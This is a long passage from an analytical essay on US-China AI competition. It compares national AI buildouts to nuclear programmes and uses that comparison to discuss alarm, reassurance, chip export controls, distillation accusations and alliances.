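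His distinction between statements that are risky to make and those that aren't is more useful. A leader who promises a bomb can expect sanctions, while a leader who promises to win at AI can expect investment and approval at home. The AI promise is therefore less risky than the Shah's was, and leaders with harmless aims have every reason to make it.

### Leading an industry or ruling the world

In the best-known remark about AI supremacy, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren on 1 September 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it led. His "ruler of the world" remark is perhaps the most menacing statement on the subject, but Russia has never been close to leading in AI and had little prospect of acting on it.

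China's government had published its own plan that July. By 2030 it wanted Chinese AI to reach "world-leading levels" and China to become "the world's primary AI innovation center", in the translation that the journalist Lovely quotes in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The plan also aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Lovely considers this a target for normal industrial growth, and later events support him. China's core AI industry passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to official figures in *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). If the two figures measure the same thing, China met the target five years early, but it still trails the United States in advanced chips and computing infrastructure.

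Official American language has been more dramatic. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan opened by declaring a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence". That November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research with AI, and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

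These three statements make different claims. The Action Plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Any government wants most of that for an important industry, and a country can dominate a market without threatening anyone's survival. The commission's proposal is more worrying for a rival because its goal is a capability instead of a market share, and it is modeled on a project that produced a weapon. The Genesis Mission uses the same model for a much less threatening goal, a shared platform of scientific data, supercomputers and AI tools. But the Energy Department, which runs the mission, also maintains America's nuclear warheads, so a suspicious foreign official could easily find the comparison sinister.

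In 2026 both governments were still talking about the race. On 14 September Trump posted, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so" (Mint, 2026). He added that whoever wins in AI wins, according to Vanguardia's *El jefe de los servicios de inteligencia chinos advierte que la IA*.

Xi had sounded different on 17 July, when he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also urged countries to encourage open-source development and share AI's benefits (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Xi's language for Chinese officials is more competitive. In an article published on 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, quoted Xi's instruction to "firmly retain the initiative in the development and governance of artificial intelligence". Chen himself called AI "a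 new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). He also wrote that whoever uses algorithms to perceive more sharply and strike more accurately will take the initiative on the battlefield.

An analyst who counted threatening phrases would find more on the American side, but that would be weak evidence that China's aims are milder. The United States is ahead, and a country that is behind has good reason to oppose a monopoly, as Putin did, whatever it would do if it caught up.

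### Was China racing to AGI?

When the commission published its proposal, Jacob Helberg, one of its members, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence of this and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States build it.

He also found signs that its writers did not know the subject well. They referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. They defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Those are two different standards, so it isn't clear what the proposed programme was supposed to achieve. Helberg had not replied to Lovely's request for comment when the article came out.

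Lovely acknowledges that this strong criticism of the report leaves open what China was doing. Some Chinese companies have since joined the race. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.AI, told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, and Mint reports that Z.AI and other Chinese companies have named AGI as their goal. The government's language has a different emphasis. Chen writes that AI is a strategic industry and asks for "an application-oriented approach". Helberg's sentence now fits several Chinese companies, but this evidence doesn't prove that it fits the Chinese state.

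If the chance that the winner's lead would be permanent made it too dangerous to wait for proof, as a defender of the commission could argue, it would justify a crash programme against any capable rival, whatever the rival said or did. The commission should also have considered how Chinese officials might interpret its proposal, which, as Lovely points out, made the United States the only superpower with a government commission publicly calling for a militarised race to superintelligence.

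Lovely compares the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake and concealed his country's weakness by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The Americans responded by building more missiles.

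### How rivals have reacted

Washington has cited Chinese ambitions when acting against China's AI industry. When the Commerce Department announced its controls on advanced chips in October 2022, one of its assistant secretaries mentioned China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, along with its surveillance of Chinese citizens and the modernisation of its armed forces. The 2017 plan therefore passes the test of having drawn a reaction, but only loosely. The United States would probably have restricted the chips because of their military uses even without the plan's 2030 goal.

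Beijing's strongest recent reaction was to a product, Anthropic's Mythos. Its release alarmed Chinese officials, who pushed domestic companies to match its ability to find security flaws. Z.AI said in August 2026 that it had done so. Shorouk News' *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر* reports that Chen's article also names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

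Xi and Chen do complain about American policy, mainly about what Washington does with its lead in AI. In Shanghai, Xi criticised "overstretching the national security concept", which Mint took as a reference to the chip controls. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports Chen's warning that countries with a lead in AI may use national security as a reason to restrict technology and "monopolize" industry standards. If American talk of dominance worries them, the chip controls give them a concrete example of what it can mean.

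Chen's article is probably more useful as a guide to what Beijing fears than to what it plans. His longest-standing responsibility is the security of the Communist Party's rule, and he put deepfakes, rumours and "cognitive warfare" by hostile forces high on his list. Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, concludes that the Party worries most about keeping control of politics. An American official who knew this would know which uses of AI Beijing might see as an attack, even if they seemed minor in Washington. Some caution is still needed, because a security minister gains influence when his colleagues are frightened. The presentation also varies with the audience, and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), written for readers of English, leads with his call for better regulation.

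### Company heads and their other audiences

Many of the boldest predictions about AI come from the people who sell it. Their audience includes investors, customers, regulators and engineers they hope to hire, and foreign governments are listening too.

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" for the world and that the United States should keep its chip controls. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The essay could have been a sincere warning, publicity for a powerful product, a bid for rules that suited the company, or some mixture. Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. Amodei had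 made his essay easy to read that way by asking for both restraint at home and restrictions on China.

Costly acts by companies deserve more attention than forecasts. Halter reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suspended plans to list the company on the stock market while calling for a slowdown. Giving up or delaying the money from a listing would be a better sign of real concern than another prediction, though companies also postpone listings for ordinary financial reasons.

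Mueller worries that a leading country can frighten an insecure rival by overselling what AGI will do for its armed forces. He advises the American government not to do this, but he thinks it has a relatively small voice compared with companies and individuals who want to encourage investment. An investor can dismiss an executive's promise of a revolution by 2028 as salesmanship, but a military planner abroad may find that harder because ignoring a true warning could be disastrous.

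Foreign planners may also fail to distinguish a company from the state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military writers interpreted AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If that habit persists, Beijing could read an executive's sales pitch as something close to a statement of American policy.

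### Promises made before power shifts

A country that leads in AI might want to reassure its rivals rather than impress them. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince others that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it were able to. One method is tying hands, which means making a public commitment that would be damaging to break. An American president could promise to respect other countries' sovereignty however powerful American AI became. Breaking the promise would hurt the country's reputation and might anger voters and allies.

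AI could change both the gain from breaking a promise and the penalty for it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an aggressive American government has promised not to bully a rival. Breaking the promise today would gain it 30 points but lose it 50 in trade and trust, so it keeps the promise. Then AGI raises the gain to 200, and the penalty falls to 20 because the United States needs other countries less. The same government now breaks its promise, while a peaceful one would still keep it. The rival could not have told the two apart beforehand, because both would have kept the promise until AGI arrived.

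Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Voters may not help much, since it is unclear whether Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain from it. A survey experiment that Patell and Guest cite found that the prospect of punishment can make assurances believable, but it presumably did not involve a gain as large as lasting dominance over the world.

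Intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A rival might believe one president's promise and still fear the next president. It might also fear what the same president would want once he discovered that nobody could stop him. This makes leaders' records, which Fuhrmann thinks governments use to judge them, a less useful guide. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials known for restraint, but nobody has a record of behaving well with that much power.

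Spending money in advance does not solve the problem either. In many disputes, a government can prove it is serious by accepting a loss that a less committed government would refuse. But an aggressive government waiting for the chance to dominate has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack, so it would willingly spend as much as a peaceful one would. The same reasoning applies to China's recent gestures. *China's Xi calls for 'secure, controllable' AI as competition with US grows* (ul Khaliq, 2026) reports that twenty-nine countries have agreed to form an AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, and that Xi has offered developing countries 5,000 training opportunities. These may be useful, but a China that hoped to dominate could easily afford them.

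A more promising option is a deposit that the country loses if it breaks its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them after an act of aggression. In the example, the chips would have to be worth more than 180 points to the United States to cover the gap between the gain and the penalty. A country with overwhelming power might also take the chips back. Patell and Guest admit that Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

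Congress could take the more conventional step of tightening its control over first strikes and covert action. The wording would matter, because one earlier bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might need no troops and end within hours. Mentioning such weapons in new rules could also backfire, because a rival might conclude that the United States was about to have them.

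Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the specifications for how their models should behave. This would have a little value as a public statement, but it would not work as a guarantee at present, because developers cannot reliably make models refuse forbidden requests and a rival could not rule out a secret model with different instructions.

All of this assumes that the rival expects American dominance and aggression. Real governments are less certain, which makes reassurance easier. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 20% chance that AI can produce a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first if so, and a 40% chance that it would then use it to threaten China's survival. The chance of all three is 4%. Modest measures that halved the last figure would reduce the total to 2%. That could be enough to make a risky attack look foolish, even if no single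 promise was fully believable.

A rival would still judge any reassurance alongside everything else it sees and hears. Mueller notes that foreign audiences can almost always find words or actions that fit their existing suspicions, and that they usually give actions more weight when the two conflict. A pledge to respect Chinese sovereignty would reach Beijing alongside the chip controls and the phrase "global dominance". Nuclear history suggests that even formal treaties may do less than their supporters hope. Officials in Moscow and Washington largely stopped worrying about a West German bomb after the country ratified the NPT in 1975. But across all the latent states in Fuhrmann's data, ratification had no clear effect on disputes once he allowed for other differences.

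Patell and Guest see more value in talks that continue for years than in a single declaration. Private assurances are easy to give, but officials who meet regularly can learn which commitments the other side believes, and may notice when its aims begin to change. The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 could serve that purpose if it outlasts the leaders who set it up.

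## Does enmity decide whose AI buildout causes alarm?

In the early 1960s President Kennedy seriously considered using force to stop China's nuclear programme. Britain had worked towards a bomb about a decade earlier, but Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, calls an American attack on British facilities unthinkable. Britain was an ally, while American troops had recently fought a Chinese army in Korea. If enmity explains most of the alarm about nuclear programmes, it may also explain why Washington worries about Chinese data centres and hardly mentions French ones.

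### The programmes that rivals attacked

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that a country targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a state without nuclear weapons. The first were Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. Iran and then Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1980 and 1981, Iraq repeatedly hit Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr, and Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona plant in 1967 but held back, and Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta that India abandoned at the last minute.

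In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one country struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Using statistical tests, they found that this was more likely if the two countries had a history of violent conflict, if the target state was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged.

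The coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If it comes from a logistic model, the usual kind for yes-or-no outcomes, a one-unit rise in Fuhrmann and Kreps' measure of past violence multiplies the odds by about 17. The 95% confidence interval for that multiplier runs from 2.4 to about 124, so a violent history very probably matters, but the size of its effect is unclear from these data. Another team reran the original code on the original data in 2020 and got the same coefficient, which rules out a calculation error but not a fault in the data or the model.

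Some of this relationship exists only because countries at war bomb many kinds of target. Iraq's raids on Bushehr, for example, were part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry. Israel's attacks of 1981 and 2007 are better evidence because no war was already under way. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, although Algeria may have wanted a bomb and was slow even to consider normal relations with Israel. Fuhrmann thinks Israel held back partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

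Autocracy is harder to assess. Every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, even though democracies such as Australia, France and India had considered building the bomb or had built it. But the plans that were never carried out include two by authoritarian states against democracies, Egypt's against Israel and Pakistan's against India in 1984. Democracies may be reluctant to attack each other's programmes, while autocracies may not care whether the target is a democracy.

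Fuhrmann and Kreps found in a 2009 working paper that the fear of retaliation or condemnation does not seem to have deterred attackers much, and that governments would accept serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. But India held back from attacking Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation, and George W. Bush refused Israel's request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback". With so few cases, a statistical test could easily miss an effect that decided several of them.

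The United States and China fit this pattern only in part. China is autocratic and the two governments' interests diverge, but they have not fought each other since the Korean War. Indian and Chinese soldiers killed each other on their border in 2020, so judging by violent history alone, India should be more alarmed by Chinese AI than the United States is. The statistics also cover targets without nuclear weapons, whereas China could respond to an attack on its data centres with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but decided against it.

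### Who ordinary people would bomb

In the historical cases, enmity, autocracy and the lack of an alliance tend to occur together. Researchers can separate them in an experiment by inventing countries that have some of these traits but not others.

*Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks, 2013) reports such an experiment, run in opinion polls of 762 British and 1,273 American adults. Respondents read about an unnamed country that would soon have its first nuclear bomb, and said whether they would support a military strike on its nuclear facilities. The descriptions varied at random in whether the country was a democracy and whether it had a military alliance with the respondent's own country. Because the alliance varied separately, the effect of democracy could not come from people assuming that a democracy must be an ally.

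Support for a strike was 11 to 13 percentage points lower when the country was a democracy. In Britain, about 34% supported striking a non-democracy and about 21% a democracy. In the United States, the figures were about 53% and 42%. Tomz and Weeks attribute the difference mainly to the beliefs that a democracy is less threatening and that attacking one is morally worse. Expectations that the strike would cost more or fail were not the main reason.

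Regime type also leaves much of the American result unexplained, since about four in ten respondents would have supported bombing a democracy for building a weapon. The short description of the country may also have led respondents to assume traits it did not mention, such as being rich or mainly white. And the public does not choose targets, so officials could plan a secret cyberattack on a training run without consulting voters.

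*Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2017) used a large survey experiment in China and found the same reluctance to use force against democracies, so the reluctance can't depend on living in a democracy. If Chinese leaders shared it, American laboratories would be a little safer from China than Chinese laboratories are from the United States, but there is little reason to think they do.

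Nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment about AI, though one would be easy to design. Respondents could read about a country building the world's largest data centre, then choose between no action, limits on chip sales, sabotage and an air strike. Researchers would randomly vary the country's government, its alliances and the centre's owner. Officials and military officers would be more useful respondents than the public, though harder to recruit.

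### What Washington sees in China

Intelligence assessments, a list of companies and a technical warning make it fairly easy to reconstruct how the American government interprets China's AI buildout.

Enmity alone is evidently not enough to make a country's AI buildout cause alarm. Tulsi Gabbard (2026), presenting the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment to the Senate in March, called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and said it aimed to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. Her passage on AI names no other country. She discusses the missiles and hackers of Russia, North Korea and Iran throughout her testimony, but does not describe any of the three as a rival in building AI.

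The 2030 date matches the Chinese government's 2017 plan. China would have to displace the United States to become the world's main centre of AI innovation, so the American wording is accurate. But a French plan to lead the world in AI would also require this, and an intelligence chief would be unlikely to describe it that way.

US intelligence has remained concerned about China's AI, but its specific fears have changed from year to year. According to Dawn, the 2025 assessment said that China's armed forces probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people online. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that the next assessment discussed combat and economic competition but not disinformation. Changing priorities in Washington could explain the omission as easily as anything China did.

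The second document is a list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, which the Pentagon must update every year. The 8 June 2026 version added 65 entities, including the AI developers Alibaba and Baidu, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List* (2026) gives a net increase of 54 on the previous year's 134 firms. Being listed used to damage mainly a company's reputation, but Congress has since added penalties. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies list* reports that the Pentagon has been unable to sign or renew contracts directly with listed companies since 30 June, and that a ban on indirect contracts follows a year later.

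Supplying one's own military is a poor sign of hostility, because American and French AI companies do it too. Anthropic put its models on classified American networks, and Mistral has an agreement with France's armed forces. Companies are put on this list for links to China's military, and the law applies only to Chinese companies. Congress had therefore decided which country to treat as an enemy before the Pentagon looked at any evidence.

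Diplomacy also affects when the US raises the alarm. Bloomberg Government's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026) reported that on 13 February the Pentagon posted a version of the list that included Alibaba and Baidu, then withdrew it minutes later without explanation. Trump was expected to visit Xi that spring. The Pentagon had listed Alibaba by June, so the withdrawal probably didn't reflect a change of mind about the company.

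In the third document, released on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies sent their requests through cloud providers and resellers that hide who the user is. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that they also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

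The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google, which makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones. Breaking a supplier's terms of use and hiding one's identity are less innocent, but companies in friendly countries do these things too, and the usual result is a closed account or a lawsuit.

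The agencies link a breach of contract to a military threat by arguing that better Chinese models strengthen China's armed forces and cyberattack capabilities, which China could use against the United States and its allies. This argument appears in the NSA's release, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. It is plausible, since the Chinese military can use what Chinese companies make, but nobody would make the same argument about a Canadian company.

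American officials differ in how worried they sound. On the day of the warning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". A country that only copies will stay behind, but it could be just a few months behind and still have very good hacking tools.

### The same evidence, two conclusions

China's commerce ministry replied the next day. In the translation published in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), it called the accusation baseless and distillation a neutral method that model companies use worldwide. It accused Washington of double standards, saying American companies extensively distil Chinese models. It said the United States was using its security agencies to protect particular companies and maintain a "computing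 power monopoly". It promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese firms, but also said it wanted the AI dialogue to go ahead.

The charge of double standards is only partly fair, because a developer that publishes its weights for others to use has given permission, or something close to it, whereas the American companies had forbidden what the Chinese companies are accused of doing. The complaint about protecting companies is stronger, because Anthropic and OpenAI had made the same accusations months earlier and both would benefit if their Chinese competitors had to stop.

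The commerce ministry describes the American buildout more as an attempt to exclude others than as a threat of attack. It says the United States hoards computing power so that only Americans benefit, and Xi and Chen Yixin have made similar complaints. But a commerce ministry can be expected to focus on commerce, and Chen's article shows that the security ministry also fears American AI models that can hack. Chinese researchers also differ in how alarmed they are. The Tsinghua CISS essay was calmer than what military writers wrote about AlphaGo. None of these sources shows how worried Chinese leaders are in private.

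Both governments agree that distillation is common and useful, but they reach opposite conclusions about the same six companies. Bayes' rule shows how both can be rational. In the earlier invented example, 90% of hostile AI programmes and 70% of harmless ones kept training runs secret. An observer who thinks there is a 1% chance that a friendly country's programme is hostile would raise that to 1.3% after discovering a secret training run there. An observer who starts at 40% for a rival would rise to 46% after the same discovery, so nearly all of the difference between the two observers comes from their starting suspicions.

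So enmity matters mainly as a starting assumption. That is reasonable up to a point, because a rival is more likely than an ally to use a new weapon against you. But enmity is a poor warning sign because it stays the same whether the rival is training a chatbot or preparing an attack. Officials also risk counting it twice. An official might read an ambiguous act as hostile because China did it, then cite the act as new evidence that China is hostile, becoming more confident without having learned anything.

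### The case that does not exist

No friendly country is building AI on China's scale, so we can't test whether enmity matters by comparing China with one. In 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters that Epoch AI could identify, and China had about 15%. All other countries, including Britain, France, India and Japan, shared the rest. Britain's flagship public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 advanced chips. India's national AI programme had arranged access to about 38,000 by late 2025, fewer than half as many as xAI had in a single cluster in July 2024. France announced €109 billion of planned investment in February 2025, but much of it was foreign money for data centres that had not yet been built.

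Matching by scale is easier among small programmes, where Russia can stand in for the hostile country.

| Country | Relationship with Washington | AI buildout | Washington's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Main rival | Second largest | Chip controls, company list, public warnings |
| Russia | Adversary | Small | Chip ban, largely because of Ukraine, with little said about its AI |
| Britain, France, Japan | Treaty allies | Small | No comparable restrictions, and American firms help to build it |
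| India | Partner without a defence treaty | Small | Mostly cooperation |

So among countries with AI buildouts of similar size, only the hostile one loses access to chips. Even this comparison is weak, because Russia would have faced a ban on advanced electronics for invading Ukraine in 2022 even if it had never trained a model.

A little algebra shows what the table cannot settle. Suppose that Washington's alarm depends on enmity and capability, and that each is either 0 or 1:

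Alarm = a + b × enmity + c × capability + d × enmity × capability

Alarm is a for the friendly countries with small programmes, a + b for Russia, and a + b + c + d for China. If it is 0 for France, 2 for Russia and 8 for China, then a is 0, b is 2, and c and d add up to 6. The table doesn't show how to divide the 6 between c and d. If capability is alarming whoever has it, c is 6 and d is 0, so a friendly country at the frontier would cause alarm of 6, compared with 8 for China. If capability is alarming only when a rival has it, c is 0 and d is 6, so the friendly country would cause no alarm.

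Japan in the 1980s suggests that c is above zero. It was a democracy under American protection, and its companies were overtaking American ones in memory chips. In 1987 the Reagan administration put 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese electronics, and Fujitsu dropped its bid for the American chipmaker Fairchild after officials objected, partly on defence grounds. But nobody proposed to sabotage Japanese factories. Enmity may therefore have less effect on whether a government is alarmed than on what it is prepared to do about it.

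Researchers could also look at other pairs of countries, as Fuhrmann and Kreps did. Pakistan might fear India's modest AI programme more than the United States fears China's large one. For officials in London, Paris or Tokyo, the United States is the missing case, a friendly country with the largest buildout in the world.

### Selling chips to a rival

The sales a government allows to its rival may be better evidence of its fears than what it tells the Senate. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China chips that exceeded certain limits on computing speed and on the rate at which they exchange data with each other. Nvidia designed slower versions that stayed just below the limits. The government tightened the rules a year later, and Nvidia responded with a still weaker chip, the H20.

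The Trump administration then wavered on the policy. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20 as well, which stopped sales. By August it had agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is roughly six times as fast as the H20, to approved Chinese customers, and that the government would take 25%. Rules issued in January 2026 provided for case-by-case review, barred military users and limited sales to half the volume sold to American customers. Nvidia's newer generations of chips stayed off limits.

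The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory. A Chinese company that bought 100,000 of them would therefore need about a month to train a model on the scale that California and New York regulate as potentially catastrophic.

No American government has offered to sell centrifuges to the Islamic Republic of Iran. Russia does sell Iran reactor fuel, but a reactor uses up its fuel, so Iran has to keep buying more. A chip is much more like a centrifuge than like fuel, because it works for years and can train whatever its owner chooses. If the US government thought of computing power as enrichment, the H200 decision would make very little sense.

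Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, and that the money will help Huawei catch up. Selling them older chips, on this view, keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and a generation behind. That would make the policy somewhat like the nuclear deal's 3.67% cap, which let Iran enrich uranium, but only to a low level. But the cap reflected a real difference between fuel and bombs, and nobody has found a chip speed that separates commercial uses from weapons uses.

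Trade offers a simpler explanation for the reversal in US chip policy between April and August 2025. Washington and Beijing were bargaining over tariffs and rare earth minerals that year, and Nvidia lobbied hard for its Chinese market. Enmity between the two governments did not fall in those months, so it cannot account for the reversal. Enmity sets the general direction of policy, but other interests determine how far a government goes.

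The American government also contradicted itself in December 2025. That month, Trump approved the sale of H200 chips to China, and the Pentagon said in its annual report on China that the Chinese military still used smuggling networks to obtain restricted American chips, as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025) noted. One part of the government was describing the chips as a military problem while another was arranging to take a share of the revenue. A president can, without hypocrisy, believe that a rival is dangerous, that the chips help it somewhat, and that the deal is still worth it, though he would be less likely to accept such a deal for the last component of a nuclear bomb.

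Beijing's behaviour does not fit the enrichment comparison either. In the summer of 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, citing possible back doors, and pushed them towards domestic chips. A government that believed it was short of computing power and months from a decisive advantage would presumably have taken every chip it could get. China acted more like a country protecting a young industry and expecting a long competition.

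### Counting the wrong thing

The American politicians who warned of a missile gap were right to count missiles but got the number wrong. A rival assessing an AI buildout could make a different mistake, by counting accurately but choosing the wrong thing to count.

Most American measures concern the frontier: who has the best model, how many months behind the other side is and how many advanced chips it owns. Chan (2026), a Brookings scholar, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology across many industries and services, and are not aiming for AGI. China's "AI Plus" policy, issued in August 2025, sets goals for use instead of model quality. Its targets for new smart devices and AI agents are more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

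If Chan is right, an American who watches only the most advanced models could mistake the Chinese government's effort, which is mostly to modernise factories and hospitals, for a race to superintelligence, and consider desperate measures to win it. The same American could also be reassured that Chinese models are half a year behind, even as China's economy and armed forces put AI to work faster. That would be a mistake because a navy that uses last year's model on every ship may well be stronger than one that has this year's model only in a pilot project.

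Chan's evidence concerns policymakers, but Z.AI and other Chinese companies say they want AGI. The government may also be emphasizing adoption because it is short of the best chips, and it might become interested in frontier AI once it had enough of them. American officials can't safely ignore the companies' ambitions or the chance that the government's priorities will change.

AI adoption is hard to use as a warning sign because it is nearly all civilian and happens everywhere. Military adoption is more informative but harder to see. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* argues that the fastest military will win. To judge the speed of China's military, an American analyst would need to know how many units use AI in ordinary training, whether commanders trust it and how long a new model takes to reach them. Neither satellite images nor the number of H200 chips sold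 to Alibaba would show this.

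## Do alliances calm fears about a partner's AI?

In mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador in Seoul that, to prevent a Korean bomb, the United States could give South Korea the same "nuclear umbrella" as Japan, meaning a promise to defend it with American nuclear weapons. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, reports that the ambassador thought this made no sense. South Korea had started a secret weapons programme even though it already had the umbrella and American nuclear weapons were stationed on its territory.

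Alliances are supposed to calm nuclear fears because the protector can restrain its ally by threatening to withhold things the ally depends on, and because a protected ally has less need of a bomb.

### Protected countries that wanted a bomb

*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) concludes from a statistical analysis and a study of South Korea that guarantees significantly reduce allies' tendency to seek nuclear weapons. Yet the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy counts 12 of the 27 countries under American protection in the Cold War as having explored or pursued the bomb (cited in Miller, 2016, *Article Review 50*). These findings can both be true, because the United States mostly protects countries with dangerous neighbours, and more of them might have tried for a bomb without its help.

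South Korea began to doubt that the United States would protect it in 1970, when the Nixon administration announced that it would withdraw a combat division and cut its troops there from 61,000 to about 40,000. That August, Vice President Spiro Agnew said in Seoul that all US troops would leave within five years. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, set up two agencies that year to look into nuclear weapons, and by 1972 a programme was under way. South Korea arranged to buy the design of a reprocessing plant from a French company and sought a Canadian reactor suited to making plutonium.

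The number of American nuclear weapons in South Korea had not changed. Lanoszka concludes that allies judge a security guarantee more by the troops on their soil than by the warheads. He has no direct evidence linking the troop withdrawal to South Korea's nuclear programme, and North Korea's recent attempt to assassinate Park may also have motivated it, but the timing fits his explanation.

American officials found out about the programme in late 1974. They threatened to cut off export credit for South Korea's second nuclear power station and got France to withdraw its help. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, but it broke its safeguards agreement with further plutonium research in the early 1980s.

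Scholars disagree about which threats keep an ally from seeking nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues from West Germany's history that a protector may have to threaten to abandon its ally as well as promise to defend it. Lanoszka thinks such a threat can backfire, because fear of abandonment is why the ally wanted a bomb. He has more faith in economic and technological pressure, if the protector is willing to use it. In the 1970s the United States had leverage over Japan's nuclear technology but hardly used it, and economic sanctions on Japan would have hurt the American economy too.

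### Latency as a message to the protector

Some allies have used the prospect of building a bomb to get more from the United States. Volpe (2018) recounts in *Threatening Proliferation* that by 1975 American intelligence had noticed that Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea had sought more military help this way, while Japan bargained for the return of Okinawa. In 1973, Spain's government showed Henry Kissinger a study indicating that it could build a weapon quickly. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, interprets this as a message that the United States should do more to protect Spain or Spain would arm itself.

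Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, counts South Korea as another case, in which Park sought plutonium to keep American troops from leaving. This is hard to reconcile with the programme's secrecy, since Park could not use it to bargain with the Americans until they knew about it. But after they found out, he said publicly in June 1975 that his country would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost the American nuclear umbrella.

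The tactic may not work on every president. Fuhrmann points out that Trump has previously endorsed Japan getting its own nuclear weapons, and that if this became American policy, Japan's threat would have no effect.

An ally's enrichment plant may therefore indicate how much the ally trusts its protector, but a neighbour could easily mistake the plant for a sign of hostility.

### Chips as leverage over allies

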